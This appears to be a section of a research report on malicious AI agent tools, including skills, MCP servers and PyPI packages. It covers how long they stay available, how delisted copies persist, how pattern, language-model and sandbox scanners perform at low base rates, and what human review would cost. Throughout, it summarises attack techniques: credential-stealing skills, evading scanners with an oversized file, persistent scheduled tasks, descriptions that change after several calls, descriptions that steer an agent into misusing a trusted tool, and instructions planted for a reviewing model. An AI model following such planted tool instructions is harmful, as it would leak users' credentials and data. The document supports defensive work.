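PyPI's recent figures look far better, but they measure time from the report rather than the upload. PyPI (2025) processed more than 2,000 malware reports that year and handled 66% of them within 4 hours and 92% within 24 hours. The slowest took four days. A package that PyPI removed three hours after the first report would count as three hours, even if it had gone unnoticed for 300 days before that.

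| Source | What it covers | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm and colleagues | 174 packages, 2015–2019 | Upload | Public report | Mean 209 days, median 67 |
| Duan and colleagues | 651 packages, up to 2019 | Upload | Removal, where it had happened | Over 400 days for 20% |
| PyPI | Over 2,000 reports, 2025 | Report | Handling | Within 24 hours for 92% |
| PyPI | LiteLLM, 2026 | Upload | Quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |
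| PyPI | telnyx, 2026 | Upload | Quarantine | 3 hours 42 minutes |

Removal on PyPI is now fast, but its 2025 figures do not cover detection, so the table does not show that the typical lifetime of a malicious package has fallen from months to hours. Slow detection was still common a few years earlier. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, analysed download records for 861 malicious PyPI packages and found that 28% had gone undiscovered for more than two months.

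### The few dates that exist for agent tools

Published dates for malicious agent tools are patchy. The table also includes two PyPI packages from the attacker behind the Paperclip skills.

| Tool | Repository | Turned malicious | Reported or disclosed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ClawHavoc batch | ClawHub | 31 January 2026 | 1 February | Partly by 3 February |
| omnicogg | ClawHub | No date given | March | After mid-May |
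| Two TradingView assistants | ClawHub | 17 May | No date given | No date given |
| Copied Paperclip skills | Skills.sh | 11 July | 1 or 2 August | 2 August |
| browser-use-headless | PyPI | 13 July | Within two hours | No date given |
| paperclip-ai | PyPI | 20 July | Within an hour | No date given |

Only the Paperclip skills have a full set of dates. Zenity Labs spotted them late on 1 August, three weeks after they had turned malicious. Vercel and GitHub then responded in less than 12 hours, so almost all of the 22-day delay was in detection.

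The skill omnicogg carried an oversized file to get past scanners. According to Unit 42, the security company JFrog disclosed it in March, but ClawHub still offered it for download in mid-May, at least six weeks later. OpenClaw deleted it after Unit 42 reported it. It is unclear whether anyone had told ClawHub directly in March, so ClawHub may have been slow to remove the skill or may not have seen the public warning.

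The attacker behind the Paperclip skills was detected within two hours on PyPI but only after three weeks on Skills.sh. One likely reason is that outside researchers regularly scan new PyPI packages and have a fast channel for reporting them. However, the comparison covers only two packages and one set of skills. The packages also contained the credential-stealing code, while the skills only contained instructions to download it. Early detection may not have ended the exposure on PyPI, since Zenity Labs notes that both packages recorded downloads until 26 July, 13 days after the first one was found.

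No complete set of dates seems to exist for any malicious MCP server. Larger studies of skills mostly report counts. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that all 83 of its confirmed malicious skills are gone from the platform, and *MalSkills* (2026) describes 400 malicious skills in seven repositories whose operators had been notified but had not yet confirmed the findings. These counts don't include how long each skill was available, so they can't be used to calculate an average. The repositories' operators could probably calculate one from their records of uploads, reports and removals.

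An attack can also last longer than any single listing. ClawHub removed a malicious skill called "clawhub" on 3 February 2026, but Snyk found a variant, clawdhub1, that was still active and had nearly 100 installations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observed attackers republishing the same skill under new names or from new accounts. The repository has to detect each copy separately unless it searches for near-identical files.

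### Copies that outlast a listing

Suppose an index delists a malicious email skill hosted on GitHub. The skill disappears from the index's search results, but anyone with the address can still download its files, and other indexes may still link to them. If GitHub then deletes the project, forks (copies under other people's accounts) can remain, and their owners may not know that the skill is malicious.

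Even when a repository stores the files itself, a malicious tool can stay available as a second copy elsewhere. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that in early February 2026, ClawHub had already deleted several attackers' accounts, but most of their skills were still in OpenClaw's official skills project on GitHub. Hoppe found that AIR's test skill was also still on GitHub in September, three months after AIR had revealed what it was.

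Some evidence on forks comes from a related problem, accidentally leaked credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* followed 107 source repositories whose owners had published passwords or keys and then removed them. The same secrets remained in more than 50 forks. A malicious instruction would persist in the same way.

*Skill Constellations* (2026), a study of how skills spread across GitHub, likewise found that copies are not updated when the original changes. New skills take weeks to reach most of the people who adopt them, so a repository can prevent most of the copying by removing a malicious skill within days of its release. A third of recent copies had moved from one agent platform to another, so a warning on the original platform may not reach everyone who has the skill.

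*Towards Secure Agent Skills* states that copies from the Paperclip campaign remained in other source repositories, on aggregator sites and on users' machines after the removal, but its source, Zenity Labs, says only that they "may remain".

Package registries have the same problem with mirrors, which are full copies of a registry that other organisations run, often to give users in their region faster downloads. Guo, Xu and colleagues searched 14 mirrors for 2,035 known malicious PyPI packages. The mirror at Tsinghua University in China still had 1,661 of them (82%), one run by Tencent had 1,362, and Alibaba's had only five. Malicious packages stay on mirrors partly because some mirroring software copies new packages but not deletions.

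The 82% figure is probably too high for malicious packages in general. The researchers searched mirrors, including Tsinghua's, for packages no longer on PyPI, so they were less likely to collect a package that no mirror had kept. Still, the gap between Tsinghua and Alibaba suggests that a mirror's operator can avoid keeping most of this malware.

Malicious code can also stay available because a package system is designed to keep old versions. Developers who use the programming language Go usually download packages through a proxy run by Google, which stores each version so that everyone gets exactly the same code, even if the original disappears. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) investigated a campaign in which attackers had republished legitimate Go packages with malware added, and found 2,289 malicious versions. Of those that had vanished from GitHub, at least 99.4% were still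 available through the proxy.

After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 of the versions. A central operator can therefore act on many copies at once, but only after someone finds them. If indexes began storing skills themselves, as Holzbauer and colleagues recommend, they would also have to delete their own copy of any skill found to be malicious.

### Tools that people have already installed

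A skill removed from a repository still works for users who have already installed it. As *Towards Secure Agent Skills* explains, the agent doesn't request permission from the repository each time it uses the copied files, and the skill format has no mechanism for recalling them. Similarly, blocking a tool's installation on ClawHub or marking it as deleted in the official MCP Registry doesn't delete it from users' machines.

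Removing a malicious local MCP server from a repository does not remove copies already stored on users' machines, which can keep running indefinitely. Automated jobs that download the server each time they run are highly exposed while the malicious version is online, but they are among the first to be free of it after its removal. The operator or hosting company of a remote server can cut off all users at once by shutting it down.

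An agent's developer could build a recall function that checks a list of known malicious tools each time the application starts and disables any that are installed. Duan and colleagues proposed something similar for package registries in 2020, in which the installation program would remove any packages on a user's machine that matched a list of known malware. Whoever controlled the list of tools could also disable legitimate ones, by mistake or on purpose. The check would miss copies whose names or files had changed, unless the list covered those too.

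Without a recall, users have to learn of the problem and act on it. Duan and colleagues checked for continued use in an internet provider's records of the web addresses its customers' computers looked up. A malicious package called AndroidAudioRecorder was removed in December 2018, but computers were still looking up its server's address in September 2019. Nobody had published a security advisory, so its users may not have known. By contrast, lookups for the server behind a malicious version of rest-client, a popular Ruby package, fell almost to zero within a month of its removal. The lookups do not prove infection, since a researcher's computer could produce them too.

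Deleting a malicious tool may not end the attacker's access. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills that posed as automatic updaters and set up a scheduled task on the user's computer. The task kept the attacker's connection open after the user had removed the skill. A recall that deleted only the skill's folder would leave such a task in place, along with any changes to the agent's settings or stored memory.

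Stolen credentials can also remain useful to an attacker after every copy of the tool is gone. Zenity Labs advises treating the whole machine as compromised if an agent ran the Paperclip malware, and replacing all credentials it could reach unless the user can rule out that the malware ran. PyPI notes that its conventional login tokens are long-lived, so an attacker can use a stolen one much later. The LiteLLM attack began with such a token, stolen through another compromised tool, and led to malicious versions of LiteLLM.

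## What automated scanners detect and miss

A scanner is a program that examines a tool and reports whether it looks malicious. Scanners search the tool's files for known patterns, have a language model judge the files, or run the tool in a sandbox and record what it does. They often combine these methods. A scanner's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless tools it flags, matters at least as much as its precision and recall.

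### Pattern matching

A pattern scanner compares a tool's files with a list of rules. One rule might match code that reads saved passwords, and another a command that downloads a program and runs it at once. The scanner lists the matches, usually with a severity for each. Antivirus engines similarly compare files with records of known malware. Pattern scanning takes less computing time than any other method. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) timed two pattern scanners at 0.1 to 0.6 seconds per skill.

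Scanners typically err by flagging something that only resembles a problem. Kraishan measured how often this happened in the census of the official MCP Registry by manually checking 42 of the scanner's reports in each of seven classes.

| Weakness reported | Real cases out of 42 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a version limit | 39 | 0.93 |
| Passes a user's credentials on to another service | 33 | 0.79 |
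| Accepts connections without proper access controls | 30 | 0.71 |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 30 | 0.71 |
| Handles passwords or keys carelessly | 16 | 0.38 |
| Takes broader permissions than it needs | 10 | 0.24 |
| May run a user's input as a command | 7 | 0.17 |

The rules worked best on problems visible in a single line, such as a missing version limit. Whether a user's input can run as a command depends on how the program processes it, which can't be traced by matching certain words. The precision figures cover only vulnerabilities, but rules for backdoors face the same difficulty.

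Pattern scanners also miss problems, but it is harder to measure how many. Kraishan reports a recall of 0.94 to 1.00 within the hand-checked sample, which contained 294 flagged reports and only 120 files without any, whereas nearly all of the 248,817 files in the census had no report. Two of those 120 files contained a real problem. If that share held for the other files without reports, the scanner missed a problem in about 4,100 files, almost as many as the 4,719 reports it made, and its true recall was at most about 54%. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the number of missed files could be anywhere from 1,200 to 14,400. Kraishan accepts that the recall for the whole registry is unknown.

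### Judgement by a language model

A model-based scanner uses a language model to check a tool's instructions and scripts together against the tool's stated purpose. The model returns a verdict, usually with a written reason. In Ou and colleagues' tests, this took 7 to 97 seconds per skill. Providers of commercial models also charge for each request.

A model's advantage is that it can consider context, for example that an email skill has a reason to ask for a mail password and a spelling checker does not. It can also recognize a harmful instruction in wording that no rule covers. Its typical error is again a false alarm. Guo and colleagues explain that harmless skills also install helper programs, run commands and request access keys, so the same step can be normal in one skill and an attack in another. Small models can make the opposite error. When Ou and colleagues gave five of them whole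 skills without further help, the models were usually right about the skills they flagged but missed many malicious ones.

Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, repeated 89 scans and got the same verdict in 84% of them. Most of the changes involved skills close to the threshold. Since the attacker wrote the text under review, it could also contain instructions to the reviewing model.

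### Running the tool in a sandbox

The third method runs the tool on a task and logs what happens. In Liu and colleagues' study, each sandbox recorded network traffic, file access and requests to the operating system. The researchers started each skill in the ways its documentation described and with tasks that a language model made up from its description. They ran it three to five times with different inputs. A skill went on to human review if it sent out the planted fake credentials, contacted a server its documentation didn't mention, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly tried to gain administrator rights.

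This is the slowest of the three methods. Guo and colleagues allowed up to six minutes per run. At that limit, running 100,000 tools once each could take 10,000 hours of machine time, although many sandboxes can run side by side.

A sandbox misses anything the tool doesn't do during the test. Pandey and colleagues studied 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com. Judging by their files, half could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox. Some contained a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's settings, but no other file mentioned the script, so the sandbox never ran it. A sandbox can also miss backdoors that wait for a condition, like the one in the productivity-suite server.

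Seeing a suspicious action doesn't establish its purpose either. Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their "behavioral verification", compared with at most 1.1% for the best scanner that only reads files. But human reviewers confirmed only 157 (21%) of the 762 skills that the sandbox flagged, so the 99.6% must include the reviewers' work.

Reading a skill's files and running it in a sandbox also flag mostly different skills. In Pandey and colleagues' study, reading the files raised a threat warning for 303 skills and the sandbox raised one for 44, but only 11 skills were in both groups.

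### Why most alarms are false when malware is rare

Suppose a repository has 100,000 tools, of which 0.16% are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. That makes 160 malicious tools. A scanner with 90% recall finds 144 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 4,992 of the 99,840 harmless tools. Only 144 of its 5,136 warnings are then correct, a precision of about 3%. In general:

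precision = (malicious share × recall) ÷ (malicious share × recall + harmless share × false-alarm rate)

| Malicious share | False-alarm rate | Malicious tools found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 5% | 144 of 160 | 4,992 | 2.8% |
| 0.16% | 0.1% | 144 of 160 | about 100 | 59% |
| 12% | 5% | 10,800 of 12,000 | 4,400 | 71% |

The last row uses roughly the share of malicious skills that Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign. Most of the scanner's warnings would have been correct that week, but nearly all would have been false alarms once malicious skills were rare again.

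Because so few of the tools are malicious, better recall barely improves precision. A scanner that found all 160 malicious tools would have a precision of only 3.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% raises precision to 59%.

A precision of 3% makes a scanner unfit to block tools automatically, because it would remove about 35 harmless tools for every malicious one. It could still help a human reviewer, who would have 5,136 flagged tools to read instead of 100,000, with about one in 36 malicious instead of one in 625. The 16 malicious tools that the scanner missed would go undetected unless someone also read the unflagged tools.

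### Scores on MalSkillBench

Real scanners do worse than the one in this example. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills for MalSkillBench. They generated 3,214, collected 703 that attackers had published, and took 27 from the test files of existing scanners. They added 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub as harmless examples and ran twelve scanner configurations on the whole set. The table shows six of these configurations. Its last column applies the formula to a repository where 0.16% of tools are malicious.

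| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.16% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Patterns and model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% | 0.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with model | Patterns and model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 71.4% | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% | 84.6% | 0.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Patterns | 35.6% | 9.6% | 78.5% | 0.6% |
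| Snyk Agent Scan | Patterns | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93.2% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 26% |

Precision looks high in the test because half of the skills in it are malicious. In an ordinary repository, five of the six scanners would be wrong in at least 97% of their warnings.

VirusTotal's 26% precision is probably an overestimate. The harmless skills in the test had already passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal, so skills that VirusTotal tends to flag by mistake were less likely to be included. In the ClawHub data published by Koc and colleagues, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean. At that false-alarm rate, its precision would be below 1%.

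Most scanners did worse on attacks that consist only of instructions. AI-Infra-Guard found 99% of the skills with malicious code but 75% of those with malicious instructions, and Cisco's pattern scanner found 47% and 19%. Sentry's scanner found 97.6% of the instruction-only attacks, but it also flagged 937 harmless skills. Guo and colleagues' detailed results therefore don't support the statement in their summary that even the strongest scanner "collapses" on such attacks.

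The ranking changes completely if only the 703 published skills count. VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9%, because 609 of those skills delivered malware and VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of them. It found only three of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. Guo and colleagues conclude that tests on published skills alone are misleading, and they are right when the aim is to predict how a scanner would handle new kinds of attack. But the generated skills are spread roughly evenly over 108 combinations of method and purpose, few of which real attackers have used, so an operator who wants to stop current attacks may learn more from the published ones.

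Scores also depend on what the tester counts as a detection. Cisco's pattern scanner returns a list of alerts, and the tester decides how many alerts, or how serious an alert, it takes to call a skill malicious. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), the scanner found 73 of 80 malicious skills (91%) and flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones (55%). In MalSkillBench, it found 36% of malicious skills and flagged 10% of harmless ones. Different rules for counting detections probably explain part of the gap, and the different skills in the two tests may explain the rest.

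### A small model with prepared evidence

Ou and colleagues built SkillLite, a four-step scanner that combines pattern matching with a language model small enough to run on an organisation's own computers.

1. Pattern rules search all files for sensitive actions, such as reading credentials or contacting a server.
2. The model reads SKILL.md and lists what the skill is for and which abilities it should need.
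3. The program attaches the surrounding code or text to each finding and puts everything into one report.
4. The model decides from the report whether the skill's purpose justifies its actions.

The comparison with AI-Infra-Guard, which ran on the same small model, shows the trade-off.

| Test set | SkillLite: recall / false alarms / seconds | AI-Infra-Guard: recall / false alarms / seconds |
|---|---|---|
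| MalSkillBench | 86.9% / 5.1% / 27 | 91.1% / 23.0% / 97 |
| SkillTrustBench | 96.1% / 5.0% / 29 | 90.2% / 23.7% / 84 |
| Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills, with 299 harmless ones | 73.7% / 4.8% / 19 | 87.3% / 16.7% / 94 |

SkillLite's false-alarm rate is much lower on all three. Without the second step, its recall on SkillTrustBench dropped from 96% to 29%, because the model no longer had a basis for calling an action unjustified. But SkillLite missed 41 of the 157 skills that real attackers had published. Ou and colleagues attribute such misses mainly to harmful actions that fit the declared purpose. Their comparison leaves out Sentry's scanner, which had the highest recall in MalSkillBench.

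SkillLite's 87% recall and 5% false alarm rate almost exactly match those of the scanner in the base-rate example. In a repository where 0.16% of tools are malicious, just under 3% of the tools it flags would be malicious.

### How many skills real scanners flag

In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues collected the verdicts that ClawHub and Skills.sh displayed for their skills. They also ran two scanners on both repositories, one from Cisco and one based on GPT-5.3.

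| Scanner | Skills flagged on ClawHub | Skills flagged on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | Not used |
| GPT-5.3-based scanner | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | Not used |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Gen | Not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.8% |

These rates run from 3.8% to 41.9%, and even the lowest is well above the share of skills that researchers have confirmed as malicious in large collections. The rates also change over time. Koc and colleagues report that by 31 May, VirusTotal flagged only 8% of the ClawHub skills for which it had a result.

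All five scanners used on Skills.sh had examined 27,111 of its skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but the scanners rarely flagged the same ones.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

A repository that rejected every skill with at least one warning would lose 31% of these skills. If it rejected only the skills that all five scanners flagged, it would lose 0.12%. Holzbauer and colleagues had no independent list of malicious skills, so these numbers don't show which rule would be more accurate.

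Repositories with many skills are also more likely to contain at least one with a warning. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills had at least one warning, but 46% of source repositories contained such a skill. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installs, the share was 61%, so a user who avoided every repository with a warning would avoid most of the popular ones.

### Checking a skill against its project

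Many of these warnings disappear when the scanner also examines the project a skill belongs to. A skill that runs database commands may look dangerous alone but ordinary inside a database project. Holzbauer and colleagues tested this on skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3-based scanner had rated as serious risks. Some skills appear in several projects, so the researchers counted pairs of one skill and one source repository. They randomly sampled 3,000 of the 8,153 pairs and could download the project for 2,887 of them.

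A language model then compared each skill with its project, for about a cent per pair. It received up to 200 lines from SKILL.md and the project's README, and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. The project's subject matched the skill's at least moderately in about 72% of cases. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

This is good evidence that isolated scans raise many false alarms, but much weaker evidence that only 0.52% of the flagged skills were malicious.

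The sample excluded ClawHub, because skills there have no GitHub project for comparison. The method therefore remains untested on the ClawHavoc skills.

A pair counted as suspicious only if the skill fitted the project and the project looked suspicious, so a malicious skill inside an honest-looking project would not count. The copied Paperclip skills, for example, came with a copy of the whole project and would have fitted it very well. Another 121 pairs had a low overall score, meaning the skill had little to do with its project or the project was small and new. Holzbauer and colleagues did not add these to the 15 suspicious pairs.

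Two researchers manually checked a sample of 20 source repositories from the flagged set. They judged all 18 that were still available to be harmless, but a sample this small is compatible with a true malicious share of up to about 15%. The two missing repositories could have been deleted for any reason, including malware.

### Three scanners on ClawHub

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on all 67,453 skills in their ClawHub data: VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and a pattern scanner. SkillSpector reads a skill's instructions and the abilities it declares. Several of the researchers work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills (52.8%), and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468.

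| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Pattern scanner flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious skills, and SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues attribute this difference to what each scanner examines. VirusTotal's antivirus engines detect malware in bundled files but can't determine whether a skill requests more access than its task requires. SkillSpector checks for excessive access requests but examines little of the bundled code.

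The percentages do not measure recall, because a language model at ClawHub produced the verdicts after receiving the three scanners' results. A warning from VirusTotal may therefore have led to a "malicious" verdict. That verdict also does not always mean that a skill harms the person who installs it. ClawHub gave it to a browser skill that openly offered to get around websites' defences against bots.

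Xiong and Zhang checked a similar set of three ClawHub scanners against human judgments. Two annotators with experience in software security judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They marked a skill if they saw a definite concern that a person should review, which is a broader test than malice.

| Scanner | Flagged skills that were worth reviewing | Skills worth reviewing that it flagged |
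|---|---|---|
| Model-based scanner | 67% | 61% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |
| Pattern scanner | 75% | 22% |

The annotators thought 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged were worth reviewing, so a clean result from all three scanners was weak reassurance. These rates apply to only 276 skills, because Xiong and Zhang needed listings whose files still exactly matched an archive from 20 March. These older, unchanged skills may not resemble the rest of ClawHub. ClawHub has also replaced some of its scanners since then.

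### Malicious intent and excessive power

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a tool's author means harm with how much harm the tool could do. Pandey and colleagues scored the two separately. They rated 338 (5.4%) of the 6,309 skills they scanned in July and August 2026 as suspicious or malicious. Their "exposure" score measures how far a skill's abilities reach, regardless of its author's intent.

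| Verdict on intent | Low or medium exposure | High or critical exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,665 | 1,306 |
| Suspicious or malicious | 23 | 315 |

Four out of five skills with high or critical exposure had a benign verdict. A legitimate email skill, for example, needs a password and an internet connection, just as a skill that steals mail does. In the study, 397 skills had access to both credentials and the network. A scanner that treats this combination as a sign of malice will flag legitimate email skills, but one that looks only for malice will not show users how much access they are granting.

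Reviewers read in full 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had rated benign and found none malicious. Up to about 2.1% of the benign group, or around 125 skills, could still be malicious. The 5.4% figure is less certain because Pandey and colleagues had not finished checking the flagged skills and do not report what share of the flags were correct. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly presented as hacking tools, which security professionals also use. Metano Labs, the company that built the scanner, employs several of the researchers, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner.

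A tool's power is easier to judge than its author's intent, because power depends on what the files make possible. Assessing power is also useful for honest tools, since an attacker could take one over later. But power is a poor reason to reject a tool. Banning every skill with high or critical exposure would remove a quarter of this sample, and most of those skills had a benign verdict.

### Why no program can check every program

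Better scanners could reduce all of these errors, but no scanner can be right about every possible program. The proof is short.

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. It accepts any program, always finishes and correctly answers "harmful" or "harmless".
2. A programmer could then write a new program that contains a copy of the checker and applies it to the new program itself.
3. If the answer is "harmless", the new program deletes the user's files. If the answer is "harmful", it stops and does nothing.
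4. Both answers are wrong, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The mathematician Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

The proof only rules out a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. Useful checkers lack at least one of these properties. A checker can report that it can't decide, and the repository can then refuse the tool, as ClawHub does with compiled Python files that its scanner can't inspect. A checker can also make some errors, as every scanner described here does. The program in the proof is also very different from the malicious skills that researchers have found, most of which don't conceal their harmful text or code.

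Other limits matter more in practice. The effect of a skill's prose depends on which model reads it, what other tools the agent has and what the user asks for, so scanners have no single behaviour to predict. Scanners may not have access to some of the relevant material, such as a remote server's code, or the material may not exist yet, as in AIR's demonstration. The same code for copying every email to a second address could be used to steal the mail or to archive it for the user's employer, and the difference lies in what the user has agreed to.

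## The work of reviewing every tool

About 19 full-time reviewers could have spent 30 minutes reading each release in the official MCP Registry during its first eleven months. A language model could have done a much shallower check for a few thousand dollars. Neither could have inspected all the relevant code, because some of it is private, missing or not chosen until installation.

### How many reviewers the official registry would need

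Kraishan's census contains 72,606 version records, published between September 2025 and August 2026. That is about 217 a day. Reviewing each one for 30 minutes would take 108 hours a day, or 759 hours a week, which is the work of 19 people on a 40-hour week.

The 30 minutes is an assumption, and the number of reviewers rises in direct proportion to it.

| Time per release | Hours of review a day | Full-time reviewers |
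|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 18 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 108 | 19 |
| 2 hours | 433 | 76 |
| 8 hours | 1,734 | 303 |

Holidays, second opinions and appeals from rejected developers would add to these numbers.

Half an hour is short for a first review. Kraishan downloaded 1.9 GB of text from 13,051 source repositories, an average of about 146 KB each, even with a limit of 40 files per repository. That is as long as a 24,000-word document, which a reviewer would have to read at 800 words a minute to finish in half an hour. A few large projects raise the average, so many servers would take less time.

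Updates are quicker to review because a reviewer can read only what changed. About 70% of the records are updates to servers already listed. If a first release took an hour to review and an update took ten minutes, the registry would need 16 reviewers.

A few publishers inflate the number of releases to review. One server had 1,159 versions, which would take one reviewer more than 14 weeks at 30 minutes each. A repository can limit how much each account publishes. PyPI cut its limit on new projects from 40 an hour to four a day for each uploader, according to bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap*. Under that limit, the ClawHub account hightower6eu would have needed three months to publish the 354 skills it uploaded in one day. The limit covers only new projects, so it would not have slowed the server with 1,159 versions.

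The eleven-month average also doesn't show how fast the registry grew. Between the end of April and the end of July 2026, it gained about 174 new servers a day. Reviewing their first releases alone would have occupied 15 of the 19 reviewers. ClawHub was adding about 133 skills a day in early summer, enough to occupy another 12 people, not counting updates.

### What a language model can check for $2,300

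Holzbauer and colleagues paid about $0.0097 for each comparison between a skill and its project. At that price, checking all 238,180 skills in their collection would cost about $2,300, or about $500 with caching, which lets the model's provider reuse text it has already processed. Checking all 72,606 records in the official MCP Registry would cost about $700 without caching.

The model received at most 500 lines per case, and about a third of the projects contained no code. It checked only whether skills that two scanners had already flagged fitted their projects. The $2,300 therefore excludes the cost of the first scans and doesn't cover a safety review.

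Reading more code would still be cheap. If the cost rises in proportion to the text and a line averages 40 characters, reading 146 KB of code would cost about 7 cents, and reading that much for each of the registry's 72,606 records would cost about $5,000. That covers a single reading, but not tracing how data moves through the program, inspecting its dependencies or testing suspicions.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes a deeper review project, VIPER-MCP, as covering 39,884 source repositories on GitHub. The project used a program to trace how outside input flows through a server's code, and a language model to draft exploits for what the program found. This method looks for vulnerabilities, where a stranger's input could reach a dangerous operation, but a backdoor may need no such input. For example, the line added to postmark-mcp sent every email to a fixed address. There is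 still little evidence on what deep model review costs or how many backdoors it finds in agent tools.

The model's warnings also create work for people. Suppose a scanner checks all 217 daily releases and a person spends 30 minutes on each false alarm. This would take one full-time reviewer at a false-alarm rate of 5%, close to SkillLite's, and more than four at 23%, the rate of Sentry's scanner in MalSkillBench. Both numbers are far below 19, but nobody would read the malicious tools that the scanner had passed.

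Some of the work can also fall to the tools' developers. At a meeting in May 2026, a few open-source maintainers discussed the growing number of vulnerability reports that people write with language models. The Python Software Foundation's *Everything Security at PyCon US 2026* (2026) cites an anecdotal estimate that handling reports used to take about 20% of the time spent on a project and now takes "almost all" of it. Many of the reports were duplicates or very low quality, but the number of valid reports had also risen.

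### Code that a reviewer cannot read

Kraishan could not obtain source code for 7,290 of the 21,643 servers in the official registry (33.7%).

| Reason | Servers |
|---|---|
| No usable GitHub link in the record | 4,453 |
| Link to a source repository that no longer resolves | 2,548 |
| No files that met the download rules | 263 |
| Files unavailable or blocked | 26 |

Kraishan looked only on GitHub, but a reviewer could inspect some of these servers by downloading their packages from npm or PyPI. That would be better, since the package is what users run. A repository could also refuse any tool without public source code.

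Such a rule would not be enough for remote servers, because the operator can publish one program and run another. Padilla notes that live servers may also differ from their source code or registry entry for ordinary reasons, such as a different version or changed settings. A reviewer without access to the operator's computer can only send requests and study the replies.

Padilla tested 414 remote servers in this way in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities. One test requested a server's list of functions twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a single call, to see whether the descriptions changed. This test alone would have missed the productivity-suite server, which changed its descriptions after the third call. Longer testing would still miss a remote email server that delivered each message correctly but kept a copy, because its replies would look the same as those of a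 server that kept none.

Remote servers can also stop responding before a reviewer tests them. Of 464 servers that Padilla reached on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not respond three days later. Some may have been offline only briefly, but a review team with a week's backlog would be unable to test many entries.

Dependencies are a problem for reviewers even when all the code is public, because an installer may pick a library version that was released after the review.

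On PyPI, an exact version number does not always determine which files a user gets, because a publisher can add files to an existing release. A user who pins version 1.0.0 may then get one of the new files. According to bernat.tech, Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, asked at the May 2026 summit whether PyPI should close each release after a period such as seven days. Users can already protect themselves by pinning to a hash. An approval would therefore have to specify the exact files of the tool and all its dependencies, and users' installers would have to reject any others.

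### How well 20 people spotted malicious servers

Where no central body reviews tools, users have to review them themselves. Song and colleagues tested how well people do this, using an imitation marketplace of 13 MCP servers, each with a description, source code and setup instructions. Four of the servers were malicious, each using a different kind of attack. The 20 participants were mostly developers, researchers and students, and 18 knew something about MCP.

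1. Participants first chose servers for a travel-planning agent, without any warning. They picked about three each, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious server.
2. The researchers then revealed that four of the 13 were malicious and asked participants to find them. One person found all four, and eight found none.
3. Finally, the researchers identified the malicious servers and asked how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four correctly.

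The 15 out of 20 is close to chance, since someone who picked three of the 13 servers at random would have a 71% chance of including a malicious one. The participants' judgement therefore gave them little or no protection, but the figure doesn't predict how often people install malicious tools in practice. If only 0.16% of tools were malicious, the share Liu and colleagues confirmed among skills, three random picks would include one about 0.5% of the time.

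The second task is more informative about reviewing. Participants found an average of 1.15 malicious servers, while someone who named four at random would find 1.23 on average. They may have named fewer than four, and Song and colleagues do not report how many harmless servers participants flagged as malicious. The six participants who worked in security found an average of 2.2, compared with 0.7 for the others, though one of the six found none.

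Fourteen participants relied mainly on reading the source code. Three used language models available in 2025 to analyse it, which exposed suspicious functions in two of the four attacks. One of the three said the models missed the attack in which a server's description steers the agent into misusing another, trusted tool.

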